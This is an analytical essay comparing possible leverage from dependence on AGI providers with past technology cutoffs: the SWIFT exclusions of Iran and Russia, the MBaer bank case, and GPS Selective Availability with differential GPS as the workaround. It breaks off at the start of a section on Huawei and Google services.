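# How leverage from dependence on an AGI provider would differ from historical technology cutoffs

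## What gives a technology cutoff its force

A technology cutoff is the withdrawal of a technical service from users in another country, usually on a government's orders. The company or project that runs the service is the provider, the government with legal power over it is the provider state, and a country whose government or economy relies on the service is a dependent state. Governments have used cutoffs in banking (through SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks), in phone software and, in 2026, in artificial intelligence. Some cutoffs are meant only to weaken a rival, but often the provider state wants something, and the cutoff matters mainly as a threat. Leverage is the ability to change another state's behavior by threatening it with a loss it cannot easily avoid.

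Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, would be an unusually broad service, but controlling it would not necessarily give a state unlimited leverage. Usefulness alone is a poor guide to leverage. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem since the 1940s, and they explain leverage largely by what the target can do once the service is gone.

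### Who can do without whom

The modern study of the subject starts with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Germany arranged its trade between the wars to gain power over its neighbours. Hirschman doubted Adam Smith's expectation that free trade would run through so many small channels that nobody need fear the closing of one. Both sides gain from trade, but they need not gain equally, and the side that can more easily do without it can threaten to end it. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up two per cent of the neighbour's imports. Ending the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience the large one.

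How well a country can cope with a cutoff depends partly on how much time it has had to adjust. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity, the loss a country suffers before it has changed anything, from vulnerability, the loss that remains after it has adjusted as well as it can. A country can be very sensitive but hardly vulnerable. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. China curbed exports, and American shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, and the dependence was over. Dependence on refined rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, would take longer to end, because China refines roughly 90 per cent of them and a typical mining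 project takes nine years to reach production.

Hirschman, and Keohane and Nye after him, thought mostly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few hubs, because a hub is cheaper to use and often becomes more valuable as others join it. Once most of the traffic runs through the hub, leaving it alone is costly, and leaving it together takes coordination. A state with power over the hub can then shut others out, or punish them for using it. This is the chokepoint effect. (The same position also lets a state watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.)

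To gain leverage from a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to act. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, as long as they agreed with one another. In internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the network.

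AI services may not form hubs in this way. A payment network is no use to a bank if no other bank uses it, whereas a hospital can get good work from an AI model that no other hospital uses. Economies of scale seem to explain concentration in AI better, and they can produce similar exposure. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that scale and specialisation, the usual sources of the gains from trade, also leave countries with poor domestic substitutes, and they include AI among the technologies where this happens.

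### Putting a number on the loss

These ideas fit into one sum. For each month after the cutoff, take what the service would have been worth and subtract what the fallback is worth, the fallback being whatever users can still run or do. Add up the months, then add the switching cost, which is the one-time money, time and disruption needed to move to another service:

Loss = switching cost + Σ (value of the service − value of the fallback), summed over the months after the cutoff.

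Suppose a hypothetical service is worth 100 a month to its users. After a cutoff, they get only 40 a month in value for six months, and then a substitute gives them 80. They lose 60 a month for six months, or 360 in total, and 20 a month after that. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the 60 reflects sensitivity and the 20 reflects vulnerability. Any switching costs not already counted in these losses add to them.

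Over two years, the small permanent gap adds up to as much as the large temporary one. Users lose another 360 over 18 further months at 20, which brings the total to 720. A government that looks only six months ahead will fear the interruption, but one that plans for decades should worry more about the quality of the substitute. If the country had kept a substitute worth 70 ready from the beginning, it would have lost 180 in the first six months instead of 360. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) stresses that targets rearrange their economies both when they see a threat coming and after it lands, and that leverage shrinks each time. Keeping a substitute ready costs money whether or not the cutoff ever comes.

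The value of the service is the hardest term to estimate, and its price is a poor measure of it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) ties the loss from a cutoff to how easily buyers and sellers can find new partners and how much the rest of production needs the missing input. Some trade economists have instead tied the loss to the share of spending affected, which implies that a country that buys little from a partner loses little when trade stops. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) traces the effects of a missing input down the supply chain, since an industry that loses an input may itself supply many others. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. China's entire exports of rare-earth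 elements and magnets earned about $3.4 billion in 2024. The estimate presumably assumes that manufacturers find few ways round the shortage, but even a tenth of the estimated loss would far exceed those export earnings. Similarly, a ministry could spend little on AI and still lose a great deal if its access were cut off.

Even a small fallback can have a disproportionate effect. Clayton and colleagues argue that a state controlling 95 per cent of an input has much more power than one controlling 85 per cent, because at 85 per cent the target can turn to another supplier. For a medium-sized economy, they argue, an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market is enough to withstand much of the pressure. Fishman also reserves the term "chokepoint" for near-monopolies, yet one of his examples is Nvidia's share of AI chips, which he puts at just over 85 per cent. The two accounts need not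 conflict, because a rival's market share matters only if the rival can expand and is willing to sell to the target. If the market is already sold out, the other 15 per cent provides no fallback. Market share is therefore a proxy for what users would have left, the quantity in the sum above.

### When a loss becomes leverage

Even when a threatened loss is large, the target has to compare it with the demand. According to Clayton and colleagues, a threatening state can extract at most what the target would lose by refusing. In the example, a government that looks two years ahead and expects to lose 720 from a cutoff will reject any demand that would make it lose more than 720. Keeping a province or staying in power may well be worth more to it than that.

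The limit is lower still when the target has doubts. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, that the provider state cuts the service if the target refuses, and *r* the chance that it cuts the service even if the target complies. Complying is then worthwhile only if the demand costs less than (*p* − *r*) × the loss. With a loss of 720, a *p* of one half and an *r* of one tenth, the limit falls to 288. If the target thinks a cutoff equally likely either way, the limit is zero. (This treats the target as neutral about risk, which a frightened government may not be.)

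*p* depends largely on the provider state's own losses. Fishman reports an economist's estimate that a 25 per cent tariff on Canada would cost Americans about $700 a household. President Trump claimed that the United States needed nothing from Canada, which sends it more than 75 per cent of its exports, but most Canadian goods got an exemption, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate on Canada was 3.1 per cent. For a service, the provider state's losses include the provider's revenue and any retaliation. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs essay by Farrell and Newman, describes a world in which the United States faces powers with chokepoints of their own. Over time, the provider state may also lose other customers, because each cutoff gives them a reason to leave, even if nobody has threatened them. Fishman notes that European governments are paying for domestic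 alternatives to American cloud computing as a precaution.

Belief in restoration, the *r* in the sum, gets less attention than belief in the threat but may be just as important. If compliance only invites the next demand, the target might as well refuse and start building a substitute. A provider state therefore has to make a promise as well as a threat, and promises about technology are easy to withdraw. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, points out that the American powers to order a cutoff come mainly from permanent statutes, while restraint in using them usually depends on executive policy that the next administration can drop. US officials have called their promise of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", but it is not a law. Chavez argues that breaking it would still hurt the United States because officials made it publicly and repeatedly.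 Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state can gain by credibly limiting its demands, since other countries then have less reason to reduce their dependence on it.

All this makes leverage hard to observe, because a threat that works completely is never carried out. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* reports that the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset records 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including 567 threats that no state carried out. Some of those targets presumably gave way and some of those threats were bluffs, but the total does not separate them. A history of only actual cutoffs therefore leaves out the most successful threats. It also includes cutoffs that were never meant to change the target's conduct. A state trying to weaken a rival should cut it off early, but to deter a rival it should, as Fishman argues, let the dependence grow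 and hold the cutoff in reserve.

### How AI reaches its users, and how a state can withdraw it

No country yet depends on AGI in the full sense. Present dependence is on AI models, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, that a developer sets by training. Most users reach a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, through the provider's servers. They send a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre that the provider owns or rents, and the answer comes back. The parameters never leave the provider's control. A factory that has bought a machine can keep using it after the seller stops deliveries, at least until it needs parts, but a user of a remote model has no copy to run and loses the service as soon as the provider closes the account.

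Users can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without its developer. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy remotely, so these models are the obvious fallback if a provider cuts off access. Their weakness is the frontier gap, which is how far they lag behind the best model in months or task performance. They also need chips and electricity. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a stack of layers, from minerals and energy through computing hardware to models and applications, with chokepoints at many of them. It concludes that almost no country could supply the whole stack itself. A provider state with power over several layers could withdraw the model and restrict the chips needed to run its replacement.

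The withdrawal can take several forms. A total cutoff removes the target's access to the whole service. A partial cutoff openly restricts access by user, use, place, capability, volume or time. Whether a cutoff is total or partial depends on who the target is. For example, Chavez recounts that in June 2026 a US order barring only foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led the company to disable both models for everyone. A partial cutoff harms the provider state less and leaves it more to threaten, but it also warns the target. If users in the worked example lose 10 a month for six months and spend that time preparing the substitute worth 80, they lose only 20 a month from the first day of a later total cutoff.

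Covert degradation means deliberately making a service worse for a target without saying so. It works poorly as a threat because a government cannot give in to pressure it hasn't noticed, but it may do more harm than an open cutoff. Suppose a provider secretly reduces the value of its service from 100 to 60 a month when a substitute worth 80 is available. Users who don't notice will stay and lose 40 a month, when they could have switched and lost only 20.

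Four questions follow for any cutoff, past or imagined:

1. How deeply had users built the service into their work, and what else stopped when it did?
2. What did it cost them, in money, time and disruption, to move to another service?
3. What could they fall back on in the meantime, and how much worse was it?
4. Was the cutoff total, partial or covert, and did the target have reason to think that compliance would bring the service back?

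## Finance: Iran and Russia cut off from SWIFT and the dollar

Governments have cut foreign banks off from two services that news reports often confuse. The first is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries payment messages but doesn't hold deposits or move money. The second is access to an account at a bank in the United States, which a foreign bank needs in order to pay in dollars. Losing that access often does more harm than losing SWIFT.

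### Messages and money

Suppose a Turkish importer owes dollars to an Indian exporter. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, describe the route such a payment takes. The importer's bank uses SWIFT, which carries payment instructions but not money, to send a message to its correspondent bank, the American bank where it keeps a dollar account. The correspondent debits that account and sends the money through the American payment system to the American bank where the exporter's bank has its dollar account, which is then credited.

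In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative in Belgium. It replaced telex, which often required more than ten messages for a single cross-border transaction. A bank that loses SWIFT can in principle go back to a method like telex, such as a secure fax line, if its partners accept it. But if it loses its dollar accounts, it has no dollar balance to transfer by any method. It has to find another bank to pay on its behalf, and that bank then risks its own American accounts.

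Different governments control the two services, at least formally. SWIFT must obey Belgian and EU law, while the banks that hold the dollar accounts must obey American law.

### Iran in 2012 and 2018

SWIFT did not want to enforce sanctions. In 2004 it refused to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, saying that no EU law required it. In February 2012, American legislation threatened sanctions on anyone, including SWIFT, who carried financial messages for listed Iranian banks. The EU issued its own ban on 15 March, and two days later SWIFT disconnected the banks, which it called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" (Swift, 2012).

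The SWIFT ban hit about 30 Iranian banks. According to EUbusiness' *SWIFT to cut services for Iran firms blacklisted by EU*, it applied to banks already under an EU asset freeze, so Iranian banks that the EU had not listed kept their connection. The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the same banks had already lost the use of their European assets. The EU was also planning an embargo on Iranian oil for July.

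Europeans bore some of the first losses. Lipin (2012) reported in *Western Sanctions on Iranian Banks Make Trade Harder* that Iranian customers owed hundreds of German exporters $4.7 billion for goods they had already received, but could no longer pay through their banks. The figure came from the head of the German-Iranian Chamber of Commerce, who had an interest in making the problem look large.

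Many of the banks regained their SWIFT connection in January 2016, after Iran's nuclear deal with the United States and other powers took effect. Reconnection did not oblige international banks to handle Iranian money, and they still hesitated. GlobalCapital's *International banks steer clear of Iran but business is possible* attributes their hesitation to the wide-reaching sanctions that remained in force.

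The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks it had sanctioned again, or face sanctions itself. The EU had stayed in the deal, and its law did not require the disconnection. In October, bne IntelliNews' *France wants to keep at least one Iranian bank connected to SWIFT* reported that French officials were still trying to save at least one connection. SWIFT suspended the banks in November anyway. It describes the step as "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the wider financial system. The United States had no formal authority to order the disconnection but secured it by threatening SWIFT. A service may therefore give leverage to a state other than the one where its provider is based.

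France, Germany and the United Kingdom responded in 2019 with INSTEX, a clearing house for trade with Iran. It offset what Europeans owed Iranians against what Iranians owed Europeans, so money had to cross the border only when the two sums differed. Cipriani and colleagues report that INSTEX handled its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020 and was largely unused. A likely reason is that companies did not want to risk their American business for Iranian customers.

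### Russia in 2022

Russia had more warning. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Parliament called for excluding it from SWIFT. The resolution was not binding, SWIFT objected, and Russia kept its access. But Russia began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year.

Russian banks were excluded from SWIFT after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the exclusion, and EU regulations made it legally binding. Seven banks, including the state-owned VTB, lost access on 12 March. Three more followed on 14 June, including Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Gazprombank, which handled gas payments, was on neither list. Cengage's *A SWIFT Kick to the Russian Financial System* explains that the sanctions exempted energy transactions because the EU depended on Russian gas, which made up 45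 per cent of its gas imports in 2021. The EU added further measures in March and July 2025, the second of which barred EU businesses from any transaction with the listed banks.

Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, tried to distinguish the effect of losing SWIFT access from the effects of asset freezes and bans on raising capital in the EU. They used confidential records from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for settling payments between banks. They compared sanctioned Russian banks with unsanctioned ones before and after each measure, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all Russian banks equally. Exclusion from SWIFT had the largest estimated effect, cutting a bank's incoming and outgoing payments by 99.9 per cent. The milder sanctions of 2014, which did not restrict access to SWIFT, had cut incoming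 payments by 59 per cent.

Payments had already fallen by about 99 per cent between the announcement and the day the exclusion took effect, while messages could still get through. Banks evidently stopped dealing with the listed institutions before the exclusion required it, so the estimate captures the effect of being listed as well as the loss of messaging. The estimate is also based on ten excluded banks and eight frozen ones, and it cannot show whether customers paid in another currency or through another bank.

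Trade figures come closer to what the country lost. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used transaction-level Russian trade data that identify the bank behind each deal. They estimate these reductions in Russia's trade with the West:

| Measure | Imports | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT round, March 2022 | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Second SWIFT round, June 2022 | −36.7% | −17.3% |
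| Withdrawal of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

Most Western banks that left Russia did so without an order from their governments. Their departure did more damage than either round of removals from SWIFT, which fits the view that banking relationships matter more than access to a messaging system. However, firms that used Western banks may also have differed from other firms in other ways.

Governments had also banned the export of many goods to Russia. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, calculate that Western export bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's prewar imports by value, and that imports of the banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent. Jiao and Wei's findings on finance still hold when they add trade sanctions to their analysis, so the financial measures probably had an effect of their own. But the two kinds of sanction also reinforced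 each other in trade with the West, so the estimates don't isolate the damage that a SWIFT ban alone would have done.

After the first round of SWIFT cutoffs, Chinese exports to Russia fell by only 4.6 per cent, while the EU's fell by 24 per cent and America's by 53 per cent. Chinese exports held up partly because traders switched to the renminbi and other non-Western currencies. Russian exports to India fell considerably despite the switch.

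The substitute messaging systems helped less than their membership figures suggest. Russia's SPFS carried about a fifth of the country's domestic transfers in 2021, but only one Chinese bank had joined it. China's system, CIPS, both carries messages and settles payments in renminbi. IESE Insight dates its origins to 2012, just after the ban on Iranian banks, though China also wanted to promote its currency. By January 2022 CIPS had 1,280 participants, but Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3 per cent of SWIFT's, and most of its transactions still used SWIFT messages. Sharaf and Shahen's *Can countries replace SWIFT?* also concludes from Russia's experience that replacement is not easy. In 2024 the EU barred EU banks operating outside Russia from using SPFS, and the US Treasury threatened sanctions on foreign banks that joined it.

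### MBaer and the threat to dollar accounts

On 26 February 2026 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) declared a Swiss bank, MBaer Merchant Bank, to be "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* would have barred American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for MBaer, but FinCEN never finalised the rule. It alleged that MBaer had served money launderers and sanctions evaders, particularly Venezuelan, Russian and Iranian ones, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026). The day after FinCEN's declaration, according to Chavez, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation.

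The bank was already in serious trouble. Swiss enforcement proceedings that began in 2024 found that 98 per cent of the assets it took in came from high-risk clients, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN’s 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026). The bank might well have lost its appeal even without the American proposal. But the proposal probably made the appeal pointless, because a bank that regained its licence and still could not handle dollars would have had little business left.

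The threat against MBaer destroyed the company, but the proposal contained no demand on the Swiss government. Pressure on companies can still serve a state's wider aims. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that private firms can be attractive targets because they give less weight than their governments do to how giving in will affect the whole economy. SWIFT's decision in 2018 is a better example than MBaer, because it protected SWIFT and its members from American sanctions but undermined a policy that European governments were trying to preserve.

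### Why a small alternative matters so much

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for how much even a small alternative supplier weakens a chokepoint. Suppose a coalition of states supplies a share ω of the financial services that a country buys abroad, and then withdraws them. The effective price of foreign financial services rises by a factor of

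(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily users can replace one foreign supplier with another. For finance the authors set σ at 1.78, which means that replacement is hard. If the coalition controls 80 per cent of the supply, the price rises about eightfold. At 90 per cent it rises about nineteenfold, and as control approaches 100 per cent it rises without limit.

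The loss to the economy is much smaller than these factors suggest, because firms can turn to domestic banks and spend only part of their budget on finance. The full formula allows for both. In the authors' average country, finance takes 5 per cent of firms' spending and 17 per cent of that goes abroad. With those values, the formula gives the following losses when the coalition withdraws its financial services:

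| Coalition's share of foreign finance | Loss of firms' profits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 23% |

A rival that grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market thus removes more than half of the coalition's power. Growing from 10 to 20 per cent removes only about a third of what remains. Nor does the rival gain the power that the coalition loses. On the same figures, a supplier with a tenth of the market could threaten a loss of only about half a per cent. (The number of competing AGI providers would matter for the same reason.)

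The paper uses Russia as its example. By one set of estimates, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the American-led coalition fell from about 93 per cent before 2014 to about 84 per cent. Russia also spent relatively less on foreign financial services. Together these changes would have roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, which might partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected. However, the data are weak. Another series shows little change in the share, China and Russia have reasons to hide their payments, and the paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

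The formula also assumes that firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, so its estimate of the loss excludes the chaos of the first weeks. And it assumes that every supplier outside the coalition is willing to serve the target, but a Chinese bank may refuse if it fears for its own dollar accounts.

### The four questions for finance

Users had built SWIFT and the dollar very deeply into foreign trade, since almost every cross-border purchase needs a payment. In 2020 the dollar accounted for 86 per cent of the value of trade finance on SWIFT. Domestic payments are less exposed because they normally settle at commercial banks or the country's own central bank.

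To switch, many firms had to find a new bank in the middle of a crisis. Slides by Jiao show that nearly 90 per cent of pairings between a Russian firm and a partner country relied on a single bank. Some firms gave up, and the second round of SWIFT cutoffs reduced the number of Russian importers by 13.3 per cent. For governments, the main difficulty was the time it took to build an alternative. After eight years of work, Russia had a messaging system that still operated mostly within the country.

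Russian firms could still use banks that the EU had not cut off from SWIFT, and they could trade in renminbi. These alternatives worked fairly well for Chinese goods and poorly for Western ones. Iran had fewer alternatives, and the European channel built for trade with it barely functioned.

**Was the cutoff total, partial or covert, and would compliance have ended it?** Both cutoffs were open and partial, excluding named banks and leaving others connected. Iran regained access after a nuclear agreement but lost it again within three years because the United States changed its policy. Any government now considering an American offer to restore a service has reason to doubt how long it would last.

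## Navigation: the degraded civilian GPS signal

SWIFT could disconnect Iranian and Russian banks by name because every bank on its network has an address. The Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite navigation service that the US military runs, has no list of users, and its satellites broadcast free to anyone with a receiver. For ten years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and users found a cheap way around it.

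### Position from time

A GPS satellite continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light, which gives its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite,

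measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so signals from four satellites give four equations for four unknowns.

Solving for *b* also gives the receiver very accurate time, and many users depend on GPS only for that. A US government fact sheet from 2000, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, lists power grids, mobile phone towers, telecommunications networks and the internet among the systems that can synchronise using GPS. For a telecoms company, using GPS costs far less than maintaining its own atomic clocks. Financial firms use GPS time to timestamp their transactions.

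### An error added on purpose

GPS has an encrypted signal for the military and an open one for everybody else. Its designers expected the military signal to be accurate to about 10 metres and the open one to about 100, but tests of the early satellites showed a smaller gap. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in the late 1970s limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department settled on 100 metres in 1983. It switched on Selective Availability, the deliberate error that kept civilians to that level, on 25 March 1990.

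Selective Availability made the satellites' clocks run fast or slow by a varying amount, and could also make the satellites broadcast false data about their orbits. Either error caused civilian receivers to calculate the wrong distances, while military receivers had keys that removed it. American civilians got the same poor signal as foreigners. Users knew about the policy, though not the size of the error at any given moment, so it was a partial cutoff rather than covert degradation.

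The Defense Department set the error to zero during the Gulf War of 1991 and again at the start of its operations in Haiti, probably because many American troops were using civilian receivers. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House, that degrading the civilian signal is useful in wartime only if American forces do not rely on it. They also doubted that it did much to hinder enemies. GPS could make a Scud missile 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, but the degraded signal was enough for most of that gain.

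Supporters of the policy argued that if a government turned the error off in peacetime, it would find it hard to turn back on, because civilians would come to depend on the better signal and object to losing it even in a war. If so, deeper dependence does not always give the provider state more leverage. It increases the harm a cutoff would do abroad, but it also makes the cutoff harder to order if voters at home depend on the same signal.

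President Clinton ended Selective Availability on the night of 1 May 2000, and the satellites stopped adding the error within a minute or two. The government had predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20. At a station in Kentucky, 95 per cent of position readings fell within 45.0 metres the day before the change and within 6.3 metres the day after, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. Most users had poorer equipment than the station and could expect slightly less accurate readings.

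In a notice after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government repeated that it had no intention of using Selective Availability again, but reminded users that GPS remained under the command of the country's political and military leaders. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, this made the decision of 2000 permanent. A future president can reverse a policy in a day but cannot easily add a feature to satellites already in orbit. Chavez cites this as a precedent for a state limiting its own power to disable a service, though a much weaker one than allies would want for cloud computing and AI. The United States also gave up fairly little by making this promise, because by then it had a better way to deny GPS to an enemy.

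### How a known position undid the error

Users had begun to remove the error long before Clinton did. Their method, differential GPS, relies on an antenna whose position surveyors have measured to within a few centimetres. The Federal Highway Administration's *How NDGPS Works* describes the procedure:

1. A station at the surveyed point calculates how far away each satellite should be.
2. It measures the same distances with a GPS receiver.
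3. It subtracts one from the other to find the error in each satellite's signal.
4. It broadcasts a correction for each satellite by radio, and receivers in the area apply the corrections before they calculate their own positions.

Suppose the station is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite but measures 21,000,060. It broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres. A ship measures 21,020,060 metres to the same satellite, applies the correction and gets 21,020,000. This works because a wrong satellite clock affects the station and the ship equally. A false orbit affects them almost equally if they are close together, since the satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away.

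The method also removes much of the natural error, such as delays in the atmosphere. Early versions were accurate to between 6 and 20 metres, and the network the US government later built reached 1 to 3 metres. According to the National Research Council, a corrected civilian receiver in an area with a station was much more accurate than an uncorrected military one. A faulty satellite might go on broadcasting as normal for hours, but the stations could warn users within five seconds.

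Work on differential GPS was under way nine years before Selective Availability began, when Beser and Parkinson (1981) analysed the policy in *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations*. The equipment was cheap, and many ports could add it to radio beacons that ships already used for direction-finding. By 2000, 34 countries had beacons with this equipment. The US Coast Guard also built a network, which removed an error that another part of the American government was paying to add. The Federal Highway Administration recalls little opposition from the Defense Department, which did not regard the corrections as a threat to security. Pace and colleagues were more worried, and thought a hostile state with access to a correction network might develop more accurate weapons within 12 to 18 months.

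Degradation was easy to detect and undo because the station had its correct position from another source. Everyone also received the same error, so a measurement in one harbour was useful to ships well outside it. Neither condition reliably holds for AI services, where a customer often cannot check an answer independently and the provider can treat each account differently.

### Denying a region but not a user

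GPS receivers pick up satellite signals without sending anything back, so the system does not identify its users and the United States has no user accounts to close. For the same reason, Pace and colleagues judged that charging users would be difficult or impossible. The United States can, however, control access to the encrypted military signal by choosing which allies get the keys.

A military can still block the open signal in a particular area, because the signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground and a nearby transmitter can drown it out. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said the United States had shown it could deny GPS regionally when its security was at risk. That ability made it easier to stop degrading the signal worldwide. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, the U.S. government said it could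 prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilian users elsewhere.

Differential GPS does not help against jamming, because it can only correct a signal that the receiver can still pick up. But jamming is limited as a means of pressure, because the transmitter has to be within range of the target and affects friends and bystanders there as well as enemies. Jamming another country's territory in peacetime would also be a far more hostile act than closing an account.

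### Did the United States refuse GPS to India in 1999?

In the summer of 1999, India fought to drive Pakistani troops from mountain positions near Kargil, in Kashmir. Indian newspapers often report that the United States refused India GPS data during the war, and that India built its own navigation system as a result. ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India’s answer to GPS* describes the refused data as "GPS data for enemy locations", but a GPS receiver calculates only its own position.

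There is little documentation of a refusal. Lele (2016), an analyst at an Indian defence institute, found no official information about one in open sources, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* says only that the United States "reportedly" withheld satellite information, and it relies on a *Times of India* article from 2014, fifteen years after the war.

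The evidence that India used GPS in the fighting is better. Lambeth, in *Airpower at 18,000’* (2012), quotes the Indian air commander, Air Marshal Patney, who recalled that only one squadron had GPS at the start. His command bought hand-held receivers on the open market and fitted them in its aircraft. Pilots then flew level towards a target with known coordinates and dropped their bombs at a calculated distance from it. The Pakistani air force's director of operations during the war also described India's GPS-assisted bombing.

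India therefore had the civilian signal, with the same deliberate error as everyone else. The United States could not have increased that error for India alone. It may have refused something else, such as satellite images or access to the encrypted signal, but no public document shows that it did. The story is not a valid example of a provider state withdrawing GPS from a country.

Its link to India's own system, now called NavIC, is also uncertain. According to The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*, India approved the system in 2006 and launched the first satellite in 2013. Fear of a future refusal could have justified the project whether or not one had happened in 1999. Russia, the European Union, China and Japan have also built their own systems.

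India has struggled to keep its substitute running. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* reports that a clock failure in 2026 left three working satellites, one fewer than a receiver needs. The Indian military still relies on GPS and Russia's GLONASS.

### What an outage would cost

O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in the RTI International study *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the United States more than $1 billion a day across ten private-sector industries. That was a little under 2 per cent of American output, which was then nearly $60 billion a day. The loss would be 50 per cent higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS for planting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report US Would See 1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (2019). Shipping could lose about $10 billion,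 roughly a third of the 30-day total.

These figures depend on what users could use instead of GPS. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* identifies two uncertainties: whether other countries' satellite systems would fail too, and how quickly industries could return to older methods. A severe solar storm might disable several systems at once. If the United States switched off only GPS, the others would still work, and many modern phones can receive them. The figures are therefore probably too high for a political cutoff, although equipment that receives only GPS would still fail.

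The study also measures losses to the United States, whereas US leverage over other countries depends on their losses. It does show how much the United States would lose by switching off the open signal worldwide, which gives other governments a strong reason to doubt that it ever would. Regional jamming avoids most of that loss.

### The four questions for navigation

People depended on GPS much less during the years of Selective Availability than they do now. About 90 per cent of the $1.4 trillion that American industries have gained from GPS came after 2010, according to RTI International. The deliberate error mostly limited what people could do with a new technology, whereas a total loss today would interrupt work that already depends on GPS, including in networks that use it only to keep time.

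Switching is fairly cheap for a user whose receiver can pick up another system. When India told phone makers in 2022 to support NavIC, they objected that it would raise their costs significantly, but popular new models supported it within about three years. Building the other system is more expensive. India has spent $525 million on NavIC, and the project's difficulties have been at least as much technical as financial.

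The fallback depended on what users had lost. Corrections more than made up for the lost accuracy wherever a station provided them. In 2000 the American fishing fleet still used Loran-C, an older system of ground-based radio transmitters, because it returned boats to the same spot more reliably than GPS did. Corrections and a second satellite system do not reliably protect against jamming, because a jammer can block several systems at once. Networks that need only the time can run for a while on their own clocks without a signal.

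Selective Availability was publicly acknowledged and partial, and it applied to every civilian in the world. The United States attached no demand to it, so no country could have ended it by complying. The United States ended it because users had largely defeated it and the military had found a more targeted alternative.

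## Phone platforms: Huawei's loss of Google services

GPS satellites serve any receiver that can pick up their signals, but Google decides which phone models may carry its apps. In May 2019 the US government used that control against Huawei, a Chinese company that was then the world's second-largest phone maker. Its order had very different effects in China and Europe, and Huawei's response is the fullest recent example of a company rebuilding what a cutoff took away.

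### An open core and licensed services

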